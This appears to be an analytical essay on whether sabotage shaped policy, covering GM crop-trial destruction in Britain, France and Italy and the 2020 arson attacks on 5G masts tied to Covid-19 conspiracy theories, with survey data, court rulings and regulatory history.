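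In the Lords, Lord Whitty defended the government's refusal to protect the trials by keeping their locations secret (Hansard, 2003). Its scientific advisers had said that publishing the locations was unnecessary for safety but important for transparency. Neighbouring farmers wanted to know what was growing near them, and another peer made the same case for beekeepers. Ministers condemned the sabotage, but they had also decided against secrecy when they considered it in 1999, after Lyng.

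Other companies were leaving as well. Brown (2004), in *Despairing GM firms halt crop trials*, reported that trial applications peaked at 159 in 2000–01, then fell to 140, to 42 and finally to one in 2004, for a GM pea at the John Innes Centre in Norwich. These numbers exaggerate the collapse, because many of the earlier trials belonged to the farm-scale programme, which had ended. That programme accounted for 105 of the 140 licences, but the number of other trials still fell from 35 to one in two years.

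Sabotage was only one possible cause of the decline in trials. Companies also had less reason to test crops they did not expect to sell. Sue Mayer of the campaign group GeneWatch said the rest of Europe was seeing the same decline. Bayer's complaint about published locations is good evidence that sabotage drove out some trials, but not that it caused the whole decline.

Ministers later reconsidered secrecy. While Hilary Benn was environment secretary (2007–2010), his department announced that it would hide the locations of future trials and hold them at secure government sites such as Porton Down, a military research centre. To prosecute vandals, it intended to use police powers introduced in 2005, after animal-rights extremists had attacked the laboratory company Huntingdon Life Sciences. Farmers Weekly's *DEFRA plans secret GM trial sites* argued strongly for secrecy, stating that vandals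 had hit almost all of the 54 GM trials since 2000. The figure of 54 must refer to a much narrower group of trials than the official count of several hundred plantings.

### The cost to public research

Small experiments had no spare fields, so scientists had to write off their work after about 90 per cent of the attacks on basic research that Sense About Science recorded. One of these projects studied drought resistance in crops suited to sub-Saharan Africa. Almost half of those surveyed had received threats, and the head of one research organisation had called a bomb squad to his home. Mark Tester, one of three scientists leaving Cambridge's plant science department, was moving to Australia both for a safer environment and for better funding. He complained that industry's departure had left British researchers with fewer options.

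Attempts to restart trials in 2007 and 2008 met new sabotage. In 2008 somebody destroyed about 400 potato plants that scientists at Leeds University had modified to resist a parasitic worm. Atkinson (2008), in *Vandalism of GM crop puts British academic freedom under threat*, stressed that the experiment had public funding and no support from business, so the attack ended the trial without putting pressure on a seed company. An organic farmer who opposed GM wrote to Atkinson that the destruction was "an affront to democracy", which is slight evidence that sabotage could make the cause less credible to its own sympathisers.

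### The Rothamsted wheat trial

In 2012 Rothamsted Research, a publicly funded station in Hertfordshire, planted wheat that gave off a chemical that aphids release as an alarm signal. In the laboratory the wheat had repelled aphids and attracted the wasps that prey on them. Activists announced that they would "decontaminate" the field on a day of protest in May.

The scientists responded with an open letter and a video asking the protesters not to destroy the experiment and offering to discuss it. Some opponents of the trial also rejected sabotage. In the Green Party's *The rumours are wrong; I'll be at the picnic on Sunday* (2012), one protester supported non-violent direct action but not property damage, and objected to critics' use of the word "Luddite". The trial survived. The appeal may have helped by winning public sympathy for the scientists, but its effect is uncertain because police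 also kept the protesters away from the field.

After two years, the researchers found no significant difference in the number of aphids or wasps between the GM wheat and ordinary wheat. Napier (2025), who works at Rothamsted, treats this in *How to eat an idea* as a normal scientific result that only a field trial could have provided. The result also gave opponents better evidence against this particular wheat than they could have obtained by destroying it.

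### England's rules for gene-edited crops

English law has since become more permissive for gene-edited crops. Gene editing changes a plant's existing DNA, often without leaving any genes from another species. In June 2018 Rothamsted began Europe's first field trial of a crop edited with CRISPR, the most widely used editing tool. Weeks later the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU's GM rules applied to gene-edited plants (Faure and Napier, 2018, *Europe’s first and last field trial of gene-edited plants?*).

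After Britain left the EU, the government first made field trials of some gene-edited plants easier. In March 2023 Parliament passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act, which separates gene-edited plants from other GM organisms and regulates them less strictly, according to *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*. Regulations implementing the new system for plants in England took effect in November 2025. Crops that contain genes from other species remain under the older rules, and proposals to plant them outdoors still go through a 48-day public consultation.

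The new law owes more to Brexit and a new technique than to any change in the threat of sabotage. Still, it suggests that the earlier campaign did not give opponents a lasting veto over crop genetics in England. The campaign's effect on scientists has lasted longer than its effect on ministers. Napier, who saw vandals damage Rothamsted's trials in the 1990s, believes that fear of sabotage and aversion to risk have probably kept many discoveries from reaching a field.

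## The destruction of GM crops in France and the European rules

French activists first destroyed a GM crop in June 1997, at about the time the British campaign began. Most of them worked openly and gave themselves up to the police. They attacked commercial maize as well as field trials, and France eventually banned farmers from growing GM maize. French decisions also mattered abroad, because a minority of European Union governments can block the approval of a GM crop.

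### A restriction before the first attack

On 12 February 1997, four months before the first attack, Prime Minister Alain Juppé refused to let farmers grow a GM maize that the European Commission had authorised on France's own recommendation. Axel Kahn, who chaired the official risk-assessment commission, resigned the next day.

In *The GMO case in France*, the plant scientist Marcel Kuntz traces this caution to two health scandals. In the 1980s French doctors gave haemophiliacs blood products known to carry HIV, and a former prime minister and two other former ministers later stood trial. Kuntz thinks politicians have since avoided any technological risk that interests the press, however hypothetical. Then "mad cow disease" damaged trust in modern farming just as the first cargo of American GM soybeans reached Europe. In November 1996 the newspaper *Libération* warned of "mad soya" on its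 front page.

The first attack, on a Monsanto trial of oilseed rape, did not make the government stricter about maize. In November 1997 a new left-wing coalition allowed farmers to grow GM maize, though it halted GM oilseed rape and beet because they might spread in the environment. In 1998 a panel of ordinary citizens, chosen by a parliamentary office to debate the subject, asked for clear rules and independent risk assessment but did not oppose GM crops on principle. Farmers planted 1,500 hectares of GM maize that year.

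### The volunteer reapers

José Bové, a leader of the left-wing small farmers' union Confédération paysanne, became the public face of the campaign. In 1999 activists began to attack public research too, including rice in a greenhouse at CIRAD, a state institute for tropical agriculture. Courts convicted Bové several times for destroying experiments, but he went to prison for it only once, for the CIRAD attack. He served about six weeks in the summer of 2003 before President Jacques Chirac pardoned him.

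That year activists set up a national campaign, the Faucheurs volontaires or "volunteer reapers". According to Doherty and Hayes, about 7,000 people have registered. Members sign a charter of non-violence, make decisions by consensus at an annual assembly, and share the cost of fines and lawyers. They call their action "civic" rather than civil disobedience, because they see themselves as citizens asking the state to regulate more. They also support public research on GM organisms as long as it stays in the laboratory.

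In August 2007, 58 activists destroyed a trial of Monsanto maize at Poinville, south-west of Paris. About ten gendarmes were waiting in the field but said they could not stop so many people. The activists gave the gendarmes a list of everyone involved and showed their identity cards. One participant told Doherty and Hayes that a couple of the gendarmes might have helped.

The French activists acted openly and were punished more heavily for it than the British, who acted in secret. Courts imposed suspended prison sentences and substantial fines, particularly on repeat offenders. After police cracked down hard at Solomiac, in the south-west, in September 2004, some activists turned to covert attacks, especially in 2006 and 2007.

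The campaign destroyed a much larger share of field trials than British saboteurs did. In September 2003 about 1,400 scientists signed a protest petition which estimated that activists had destroyed half of all French trials that summer. Activists also destroyed about half of the trials in each of the next four years. As in Britain, they could find out where the trials were, because a Paris court had ordered the agriculture ministry in 2001 to list the municipalities that hosted them, and the ministry then published the sites regularly. In 2007 the French seed company Limagrain announced that it would end its GM research in France if the destruction continued. It later moved its trials out of Europe and named the destruction as its reason.

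Sabotage discouraged commercial growers much less. According to Kuntz, French farmers planted 493 hectares of GM maize in 2005, 5,000 in 2006 and 21,200 in 2007, selling the grain to livestock farmers in Spain because they had no buyers at home. They did so despite serious intimidation. In November 2006 Bové and 150 activists contaminated a silo holding 2,000 tonnes of one farmer's maize. The farmer used his gun, injuring nobody, and a court later fined both sides. In August 2007 another farmer killed himself on the day activists planned to demonstrate in his field, and a flyer for the demonstration lay beside his body. The flyer does not prove why he did it, but the case became part of the argument over the campaign's effect on farmers.

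### The suspension of MON810

The maize in those fields was MON810, a Monsanto variety that makes an insecticide against caterpillars. The EU had authorised it in 1998. To stop farmers from growing it, France had to use a "safeguard clause", which lets a member state suspend an approved product if new evidence suggests a risk.

Nicolas Sarkozy won the presidency in May 2007 as the only candidate who had not declared opposition to GM crops. He then invited environmental groups, but not Monsanto, to the Grenelle de l'environnement, a national negotiation on environmental policy held that autumn. Kuntz says the groups obtained a promise during the summer that the government would ban GM cultivation after the talks. A junior environment minister also met leaders of the reapers at the end of July.

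The government was slow to carry out its commitment. In January 2008 Bové and 15 others began an "indefinite" hunger strike, and on the ninth day, 11 January, the government agreed to suspend MON810. Ministers had made the commitment before the strike, so the strike probably affected only when they carried it out, or at most whether they did.

The effect of the earlier sabotage is harder to judge. Doherty and Hayes credit the reapers with putting GM crops at the top of the agricultural and environmental agenda, and the minister's meeting with the reapers supports their view. But Sarkozy had other reasons to give way. He wanted the approval of environmental groups, and most of the public was hostile to GM crops. By Luders's cost model, the concession was also a small one, since the crop covered a small area and had no French market.

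### Harsher penalties and a permanent ban

With the suspension, the government granted one of the reapers' main demands, but within months Parliament increased the penalties for their methods. The GM crops Act of 25 June 2008 created a specific offence of destroying an authorised GM crop, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a €75,000 fine, or three years and €150,000 for a research trial.

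The penalties had little visible effect. That August about a hundred activists, including Bové, destroyed a maize trial at Valdivienne in western France. For the first time, the government issued no statement condemning such an attack. By the end of the year activists had destroyed all five of Monsanto's remaining long-term trials.

In 2008 the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser, rejected the evidence of risk France had given for the suspension. The EU's Court of Justice declared the suspension illegal in September 2011, and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, did the same in November. The environment minister immediately promised to extend it and issued a new justification in February 2012, which the Authority also rejected. The Conseil d'État struck down the renewed ban in August 2013. The Socialists, who had since taken office, banned GM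 maize by decree in March 2014, just before the sowing season, and Parliament passed a law that did the same that spring.

In 2015 the EU changed its rules so that a member state could ban a GM crop without proving that it endangered health or the environment. Nineteen states have used this power, according to *The history of GM crops in Italy* (Defez, Errigo and colleagues, 2024).

Fear of further sabotage does not easily explain why the ban lasted. Farmers had stopped growing GM maize in 2008, and the last French field trial, of poplar trees, ended in July 2013 when a minister failed to answer a request to extend it. The reapers had almost nothing left to destroy, yet governments of the right and the left kept renewing the ban after losing in court. Some politicians did sympathise with the saboteurs. Philippe Martin, the environment minister who helped to prolong the ban in 2013, had publicly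 supported the destruction of field trials.

### Success or intimidation

Doherty and Hayes conclude that the French and British campaigns were successful "by any yardstick". Kuntz agrees that the French activists got what they wanted but attributes this to intimidation and to politicians too weak to resist. He says the authorities' condemnations were "merely verbal", which made trial sites a lawless area. Roland Douce, who coordinated a favourable report on GM plants for the French Academy of Sciences in 2002, received a death threat. Kuntz, a public researcher, declares an interest in the freedom to do research.

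Events in August 2001 support his description of the politicians. The Confédération paysanne issued an ultimatum demanding that the authorities destroy the trials themselves, and activists then attacked several sites. Within a week the research minister denounced "obscurantism", but the environment minister called for a debate on outdoor planting and the agriculture minister called for extra precautions in trials. Prime Minister Lionel Jospin said the destruction was illegal and that he wanted better regulation of trials. This is good evidence that sabotage could put restrictions on the agenda, even among ministers who condemned it.

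Kuntz's own chronology, however, suggests that intimidation was only part of the cause. Juppé gave way before the first attack. The main farmers' union did little to defend GM crops in the 1990s because it was trying to restore public trust after "mad cow disease". The supermarket chain Carrefour sold food from animals raised without GM feed and helped found a research group critical of GM crops.

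"Successful" also overstates what the campaign achieved. Activists drove out field trials and helped to end the planting of one maize variety, MON810, but France still imports large amounts of GM animal feed. Doherty and Hayes studied why activists chose different tactics in the two countries, not whether France would have banned MON810 without sabotage.

### The vineyard at Colmar

Researchers in Alsace tried to avoid an attack by planning a trial with its opponents. INRA, the national agricultural research institute, wanted to test GM rootstocks that might protect vines from fanleaf virus, which is spread by worms in the soil and often kills the vines. Growers would graft ordinary vines onto the GM roots. No one had sabotaged an earlier trial in Champagne, but it ended in 1999 after the satirical newspaper Le Canard enchaîné wrote about "GM bubbles in Champagne" and INRA's partners withdrew.

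*“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond* (Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson, 2010) describes how the institute went on to set up a local committee in 2003, after a first consultation in 2001. The committee included winegrowers, consumers, a neighbour of the site, a nature protection society and the Confédération paysanne. Most members opposed GM crops throughout, but they redesigned the experiment. When a winegrower asked whether the worms could pick up a gene from the roots and spread it, the researcher in charge replied that the question made no scientific sense. The head of the centre overruled him and promised to investigate every question. The researchers then buried a membrane under the plot to keep the worms in, and removed all flowers from the 1,588 vines, although only 70 had GM roots.

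Researchers planted the vines in September 2005. Four years later a man acting alone cut them off above the roots. The committee voted unanimously to restart the trial. An organic farming association and politicians from several parties, including a Green senator, sent letters of support. The researchers grafted new vines onto the surviving roots. In August 2010, 65 activists pulled up all the vines. They called the press and submitted to arrest, and Bové praised them for acting openly. Two ministers promised money for another attempt, but INRA abandoned the research, according to Kuntz. In May 2014 an appeal court acquitted 54 of the activists, ruling that the government had made an obvious error in assessing the risks when it authorised the trial.

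Dialogue therefore did not prevent attacks at Colmar, though it may have postponed them. Activists were destroying about half of French trials each year, so a typical trial had about a one in four chance of surviving the summers of 2006 and 2007. The Colmar trial survived both, and also survived 2008, when Monsanto lost all its remaining trials. But the trial was also small, non-commercial and on the grounds of a research centre, and any of these could have protected it.

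The committee could not bind people outside it. The Confédération paysanne had a seat, but that did not restrain activists who shared the union's aims. The dialogue also took seven years of meetings and about 200 public talks, and Lemaire and colleagues, who ran the trial, doubt that other researchers could always do as much. Its clearest benefit was political, in that some people who might have applauded the attacks defended the scientists instead.

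### Who started the European moratorium

The most important restriction on GM crops in Europe was informal. EU governments stopped approving new GM products in October 1998. In June 1999, the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to block all new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and traceability. Approvals resumed in 2004.

Sabotage is a poor explanation for this moratorium. Doherty and Hayes found that crop destruction was concentrated in Britain and France, but of these two only France was among the five governments that started the moratorium. Public opinion explains it much better. *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (Times Higher Education, 2003) summarises a 2002 EU survey, which found that the public was on average opposed to GM crops in just six of the 15 member states: those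 five and Austria, which had backed the moratorium. The ministers' decision three years before the survey may itself have made people more suspicious, but support for GM crops had already fallen between 1996 and 1999 in every member state except Spain and Austria.

Pressure grew in the spring of 1999 as British supermarkets dropped GM ingredients and, in May, a laboratory study suggested that pollen from insect-resistant maize could harm monarch butterflies. The French agriculture minister asked an official committee to examine the study. Later research found the risk negligible for most such maize. Dominique Voynet, France's Green environment minister, was already urging the government to suspend new approvals. French sabotage may have strengthened her position, but she could also point to the food scares and the opinion polls.

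In February 2006 a panel of the World Trade Organization, which rules on trade disputes between governments, found that the moratorium had been illegal. The ruling came almost two years after approvals had resumed, and it did not stop France from suspending MON810 in 2008.

### Why field trials disappeared

Anyone who wants to plant a GM crop outdoors in the EU for research must first notify the national authority. According to the European Commission's *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide*, these notifications peaked at 264 in 1997 and fell to 56 in 2002, with most of the fall coming after 1998. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) found a drop of 76 per cent between 1998 and 2001 and attributed it mainly to the moratorium. The moratorium still allowed trials, but companies had little reason to test crops they could not sell.

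The Commission also had researchers survey companies, universities and institutes from February to April 2002. In the previous four years, 39 per cent of respondents had cancelled GM research projects, and among private firms the figure was 61 per cent. Legal uncertainty was the most common main reason, given by about 22 per cent, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. Others cited low public acceptance and doubts about a future market. CORDIS does not list vandalism among the reasons.

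This does not rule out an effect of sabotage. Respondents who blamed the law or the market may also have had attacks in mind, and 22 per cent is far from a majority. The survey also covered all of Europe, and most countries had few attacks, so the average could hide a large effect in France.

Comparing countries helps separate the causes. The table gives the number of notifications in three periods. The figures for the last period are the count by Defez and colleagues to October 2024 minus the European Commission's count to the end of 2007.

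| Country | 1991–2001 | October 2002–2007 | 2008–October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 180 | 162 | 260 |
| France | more than 500 | 73 | 4 |
| Germany | fewer than 180 | 50 | 22 |
| Italy | 272 | 6 | 4 |

The Spanish numbers are somewhat inflated because Spain requires a new notification every year, whereas a French notification could cover several years and many sites. The Commission therefore also counted "site-years", so that one site used for three years counts as three. By that measure, Spain had about twice as much activity as France between 2002 and 2007 (3,297 site-years against 1,701), and Germany had 500.

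In France, notifications almost stopped after 2007, when Limagrain gave its warning and the government suspended MON810. Sabotage and the suspension therefore probably both contributed. Spain had far fewer attacks and kept its trials. But it also allowed farmers to grow MON810 and was one of only four countries where the public supported GM food, so companies had better reasons to stay.

Trials also stopped in Germany and Italy, without a campaign like the French one. Attacks were rarer in Germany than in France, but Lemaire and colleagues report that repeated destruction hampered research in both Germany and Spain. Germany had a strict genetic engineering law, and nobody has applied for a trial there since 2013. Italy ran about 300 trials between 1992 and 2004. A 2005 law then required anyone planting a GM crop to follow official protocols for that species, but the agriculture ministry never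 approved any. Defez and colleagues attribute the two decades without new GM trials to the lack of approved protocols, and do not mention sabotage as a cause.

Notifications recovered to 111 in 2007 and then collapsed again. Zimny (2023), in *Regulation of GMO field trials in the EU and new genomic techniques*, counted about 81 a year in the decade from 2002 and only about 10 a year from 2013 to 2022. Zimny thinks the decline probably had many causes and considers public hostility and bureaucracy important. Yet Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, points out that the share of Europeans concerned about GM ingredients in food fell from 63 per cent in 2005 to 27 per cent in 2019. Ichim includes vandalism among the causes of the decline in notifications, but also notes that the EU had authorised only three GM plants for cultivation in almost three decades.

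Sabotage may have had more influence on who ran the trials. Research institutes and universities submitted about half of trial notifications in 2002 but only 15 per cent in 2007, while the share from large companies rose to almost 80 per cent. The European Commission suggests that smaller organisations found it harder to bear the cost of vandalism or protection, though it also mentions the rising cost of running trials and a shift in scientific interest. If vandalism contributed, it weakened public research and left a larger share of the trials to the multinationals that the activists opposed.

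### Gene-edited crops and the Italian attacks

After GM crops disappeared from French fields, activists began to attack varieties bred by mutagenesis, which uses radiation or chemicals to cause random changes in a plant's DNA. EU law exempted these plants from the GM rules, and activists called them "hidden GMOs". Nine French organisations also went to court over them. Their lawsuit led to the 2018 ruling on gene-edited plants, which restricted those plants across the EU four years after France had banned GM maize.

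That restriction is now ending for many plants. The European Commission proposed lighter rules in July 2023, and Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. Regulation 2026/1388 followed on 17 June 2026 (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once authorities verify this. Plants with more complex changes will stay under the GM rules. The regulation will apply two years after it enters into force (Europe Sun, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*). Opponents complained that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders (EUbusiness, 2026, *New GMOs*).

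Italy had already made field trials easier. In 2023 its parliament removed the requirement for official protocols for gene-edited plants, with the support of the three main farming organisations. In May 2024 Vittoria Brambilla of the University of Milan planted rice that her team had edited to resist a fungal disease. Vandals wrecked the field one night in late June. Some plants survived and produced seed. Brambilla and her co-authors report that they received support from many parts of society.

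Despite the attack, the authorities approved a second trial that September, of vines gene-edited to resist mildew, in the Valpolicella wine region. Vandals destroyed the vines in February 2025. The EU adopted its reform sixteen months later.

The EU and Italy therefore loosened their rules despite the sabotage. Both had begun to do so before the rice attack, so the attack cannot have prompted the change, and it did not prevent the final vote. However, two small attacks by unknown people are a weak test of whether sabotage affects regulation, compared with a French campaign that had 7,000 registered members and destroyed half the country's trials every summer. Farming organisations had also become more supportive. France's main farmers' union did little to defend GM crops in the 1990s, whereas ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30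 European farm and food organisations welcomed the new rules.

At Parliament's request, the reform excludes plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides from the lighter rules, however small the genetic change. Most of the crops that British and French activists had pulled up had such traits. Long public opposition to these crops probably explains the exclusion better than the sabotage does, since most of the attacks were over more than a decade before the vote.

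## The burning of 5G masts in 2020 and what governments did

In spring 2020 arsonists set fire to mobile-phone masts in Britain, the Netherlands and several other European countries. Many people blamed 5G for the Covid-19 pandemic, and officials thought this belief motivated the arsonists. Governments condemned the fires and tried to correct the belief, but none is known to have restricted 5G because of the attacks.

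### The false link between 5G and Covid-19

The belief had several versions. In one, which Fortune (2020) described, 5G helped the virus spread by harming people's immune systems. In another, the illness was really radiation poisoning. In a third, the lockdowns were cover for installing 5G equipment. All are false. Radio waves cannot carry a virus, and at the frequencies phones use they have too little energy to break chemical bonds. Their main known effect on the body is to heat tissue, which takes levels far above those near a mast.

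Some people had feared radiation from masts for years, and BBC News' *Coronavirus* notes that attacks on 5G masts began before the pandemic. By 28 February 2020, Uckfield FM, a community radio station in southern England, was broadcasting claims that linked the outbreak in Wuhan to 5G. *‘Corona? 5G? or both?’*, a study of Facebook posts, traces how such claims spread from small conspiracy pages to much larger ones. A Polish article that had circulated on small pages since 16 March reached nine pages and groups with at least 3.7 million followers as Poland tightened its lockdown. A post saying that 5G equipment had to be destroyed circulated from 30 March and was especially popular in southern Africa.

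In the third week of Britain's lockdown, half of the people surveyed by Ofcom, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, had seen misinformation about the virus. Half of those, or about a quarter of all respondents, had seen the 5G theory, according to BBC News' *Ofcom*.

Far fewer people believed that 5G was linked to Covid-19 than one British survey suggested. *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories* compares that survey, from May 2020, with a Norwegian one. In the British survey, more than 20 per cent agreed at least a little that 5G caused the illness, but the questionnaire offered four ways to agree and only one to disagree. The Norwegian survey offered balanced answers, and 2.4 per cent agreed that 5G affected the spread of Covid-19.

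### The attacks

A mast burned in Birmingham on 2 April, and two more fires followed in Liverpool the next day. By 10 April, Britain had seen more than 30 acts of arson and vandalism that month and about 80 incidents of harassment against technicians (Satariano and Alba, *How a 5G Coronavirus Conspiracy Theory Fueled Arson and Harassment in Britain*, 2020). On 14 April, the chief executive of the telecoms company BT said that people had verbally or physically assaulted 39 of its engineers, in some cases threatening to kill them (ISPreview, *39 BT Engineers Assaulted by “Mindless Idiot” 5G Conspiracy Theorists*, 2020).

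The trade body Mobile UK had recorded 87 arson attacks by late May, according to The Courier's *Around 90 phone mast attacks recorded during coronavirus lockdown*. Ofcom counted 159 attacks from 1 February to 31 July. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2023) also gives 149 for 1 April to 11 November, but that figure comes from a different dataset, so the two cannot be added. The daily rate of attacks was already falling in May.

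Dutch police had registered 29 arson attacks by 5 June, the government told parliament in a written answer (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2020). The mobile operators' association GSMA later counted about 200 in 11 European countries.

Most of the masts that arsonists attacked did not carry 5G. Vodafone told Trusted Reviews that only five of its 24 attacked masts in Britain did. In the Netherlands, the government knew of no attack on a 5G antenna, and the operator VodafoneZiggo launched its 5G service only on 28 April, more than two weeks after the first fires.

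Some of the fires may not have been protests. Investigators never identified most of the arsonists, and the Dutch government thought that boredom and frustration under lockdown might also have played a part. But someone had sprayed an anti-5G slogan at one Dutch site, and people who harassed British engineers said that 5G was the reason.

### Who approved of the fires

For *Pylons ablaze* (2020), Jolley and Paterson surveyed 601 people in Britain on 10 April 2020, at the height of the attacks. Participants rated their belief in a link between 5G and Covid-19, and their current anger, on seven-point scales. They then read a short news report about mast fires and rated how justified the fires were and how likely they would be to do something similar.

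People who believed the theory more strongly were more likely to approve of the fires and to be willing to do the same. Belief had a correlation of 0.53 with approval and 0.31 with willingness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After adjusting for age, gender, education, experience of Covid-19 and a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories, each extra point of belief was associated with 0.44 of a point more approval and 0.19 of a point more willingness.

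Jolley and Paterson proposed that belief makes people angry and that anger makes violence seem acceptable, especially to people who are paranoid. Their results support this only weakly. The effect through anger was statistically significant but accounted for only 0.01 of the 0.44 points, perhaps because the survey asked how angry people felt in general at that moment, not how angry they were at phone companies. The survey also questioned people only once, so it cannot show that belief came before approval. People who already approved of attacking masts may have found the theory attractive.

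The averages matter more for the politics, because they show that almost none of the participants sided with the arsonists. On the seven-point scales, where 1 was the lowest answer, approval of the fires averaged 1.72 and willingness to copy them 1.23. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, nearly three-quarters of them women, so they were not a representative sample.

### Prosecution, guards and secrecy

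British prosecutors relied on existing criminal law. In June 2020 a court in Liverpool sentenced Michael Whitty to three years in prison for setting fire to a mast on Merseyside.

The Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator called the fires a "worrying development", according to DutchNews' *Counter-terrorism service alerted as arsonists set fire to telecom masts* (2020). Dutch masts had no protection against arson because nobody had needed it before. After the fires, operators hired guards, and a minister announced extra security for the masts that the emergency services use, as Security Management reported.

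The attacks also gave British officials a reason for secrecy. In 2023 Ofcom released the dates and general areas of recent attacks but withheld the exact locations, arguing that publishing them could lead to more attacks. The government had advised it that the information could also help spies or people trying to jam signals. Ministers had refused to hide the locations of GM crop trials, but for masts Ofcom saw only a "fairly limited" public interest in disclosure. It relied on exemptions already in the freedom of information law, so it needed no new law.

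### Broadcasters and platforms

Ofcom acted against several broadcasters. On 13 April Eamonn Holmes, a presenter of ITV's *This Morning*, said that nobody should attack masts, but he objected to the media dismissing the 5G theory when "they do not know it's not true". Ofcom received 755 complaints. Ofcom's *This Morning* (2020) concluded that the programme had protected viewers adequately because a colleague had firmly rejected the theory on air. Ofcom still issued guidance to ITV, which gave the mast attacks as an example of events that required presenters to take particular care. This is direct evidence that the fires influenced an official decision, though one on broadcasts about 5G rather than on 5G itself.

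The religious channel Loveworld had presented the theory as fact and alleged a "global cover-up". Ofcom made it broadcast a summary of the findings against it, then took no further action (Ofcom, *Decision on further sanction*, 2020). Ofcom gave Uckfield FM a similar order (*Decision*). Ofcom fined Loveworld £125,000 in April 2021, but for a different programme about the pandemic, broadcast in December 2020.

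British ministers also pressed social media companies to remove the claims. On 7 April YouTube took down an interview in which the conspiracy theorist David Icke linked 5G to the virus, and Facebook acted against groups that promoted the theory. These measures only partly worked. In one week in May, Facebook users published more than 54,000 posts mentioning 5G and coronavirus, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *Dozens More Arson Attacks on UK Phone Masts Over 5G Conspiracy Theory*. That count would include posts that mocked or corrected the theory.

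### The appeal by 15 governments

In October 2020, 15 EU governments wrote to the European Commission about 5G, condemning the vandalism and asking for an EU information campaign. They worried that mistrust would slow the building of networks and hinder plans to let operators install some equipment without permits. *EU States call for 5G ‘disinformation’ action* (Mann, 2020) reprints the letter.

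The governments came closest to a concession in the letter's last paragraphs, where they supported further research on health risks and said that people's fears "have to be taken seriously". But they wanted a debate to build trust in the networks, and did not propose to limit or delay 5G.

Most of the 15 countries that signed the letter seem to have been more concerned about the wider movement against 5G than about fires at home. France and the Netherlands had the most fires after Britain, according to The Independent's *5G conspiracy theory threatens economies and risks leaving people with slow connections* (2020), yet neither signed. An earlier joint statement by GSMA and the union federation UNI Europa listed ten European countries that were investigating attacks, and only three of them (Sweden, Finland and Cyprus) signed the letter.

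### Delays in Switzerland and Brussels

5G met official obstacles in Switzerland and Brussels, but these began a year before the wave of fires and came through ordinary politics. In spring 2019 the Brussels region halted a 5G pilot project. The region's radiation limits were much stricter than the international ones, and its environment minister, Céline Fremault, would not accept a network that exceeded them.

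The Swiss cantons of Geneva and Vaud called for a halt to new 5G antennas in April 2019. Switzerland had strict radiation limits, and officials then disagreed about how to measure radiation from a new type of antenna, which slowed permits. In April 2020, while masts were burning elsewhere, the federal government decided not to relax the limits. The upper house of parliament had already refused to relax them in 2016 and 2018, so the fires may not have influenced the decision.

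Opponents of 5G in both places could use strict limits that were already law to delay the technology, so they had less reason to burn masts.

### Exposure limits in British licences

Britain adopted one new rule that opponents of 5G might have claimed as a victory. In October 2020 Ofcom decided to make the holders of most higher-powered radio licences, including the mobile operators, comply with international limits on public exposure to electromagnetic fields. The limits come from the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific body that the World Health Organization recognises. Mobile operators had already promised to respect them, but Ofcom could not punish a breach.

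Ofcom's *Proposed measures to require compliance with international guidelines for limiting exposure* (2020) is dated 21 February, so the April fires did not start this process. Ofcom said that some radio users might not know about the limits and that it wanted to "help reassure the public", mentioning concerns about 5G in particular. Public anxiety therefore played a part.

Ofcom's *Measures to require compliance with international guidelines for limiting exposure* (2020) suggests that the fires did not make the final rule stricter. Of nearly 400 responses to the proposal, 107 came from people and groups worried about health, many of whom wanted much lower limits or a halt to 5G. Ofcom refused, saying that it was not a health body and would follow the advice of Public Health England, the government's health agency. About 240 responses came from amateur radio enthusiasts, most of them worried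 about new obligations. Ofcom did make changes to address concerns about the burden, including an online calculator that made it easier to show compliance. It did not mention the attacks when it summarised its reasons.

The rule also had little effect on 5G. It was "not specifically about 5G", according to slides by Ofcom's Fenton (2020). Ofcom had measured radiation near 5G masts at 22 sites in ten cities, and the highest reading was about 1.5 per cent of the limit (Computer Weekly's *Ofcom publishes technical data debunking 5G links to Covid 19*). It publicised these measurements to reassure people and produced a guide for local councillors, who were receiving letters from opponents.

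### Easier planning rules for masts

England relaxed its planning rules for masts despite the fires. In August 2019 the government proposed letting operators put up taller masts without a full planning application, to improve rural coverage and speed up 5G. It confirmed the plan in July 2020, soon after the worst of the fires, and the new rules took effect in April 2022.

Like the licence condition, the proposal came before the fires, so they cannot have prompted it. They also did not persuade ministers to drop it. The government had wanted the reform for commercial reasons all along, so calling it a reaction against the arsonists would go too far.

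### Why the arsonists won nothing

Much of the public in Britain and France already distrusted GM food when activists destroyed GM crops there. The mast-burners had almost no public support, judging by the Norwegian survey and Jolley and Paterson's results. A minister who restricted 5G to satisfy them would therefore have pleased very few voters.

The crop destroyers could also cite official bodies, such as English Nature, that shared some of their concerns. No comparable agency supported the claim linking 5G to Covid-19. Public Health England expected 5G to have no consequences for public health, and Ofcom cited that advice whenever objectors asked for stricter limits.

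The mast-burners had no allies like the supermarkets, farmers' union and some politicians who had helped the campaign against GM crops. Even the telecoms unions, which might have had their own complaints against the operators, joined the industry in demanding an end to the attacks because their members were among the victims. The arsonists acted anonymously and belonged to no common organisation, so no government could have negotiated with them even if it had wanted to.

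The value of the service probably mattered as much as any of this. Shoppers could easily avoid GM food, but people in lockdown needed their phones to do their jobs, see their families and call for help. One mast attacked over Easter served a hospital in Birmingham, and at least one fire in the Netherlands may have affected calls to the emergency number. The fires therefore harmed people whose support the arsonists would have needed.

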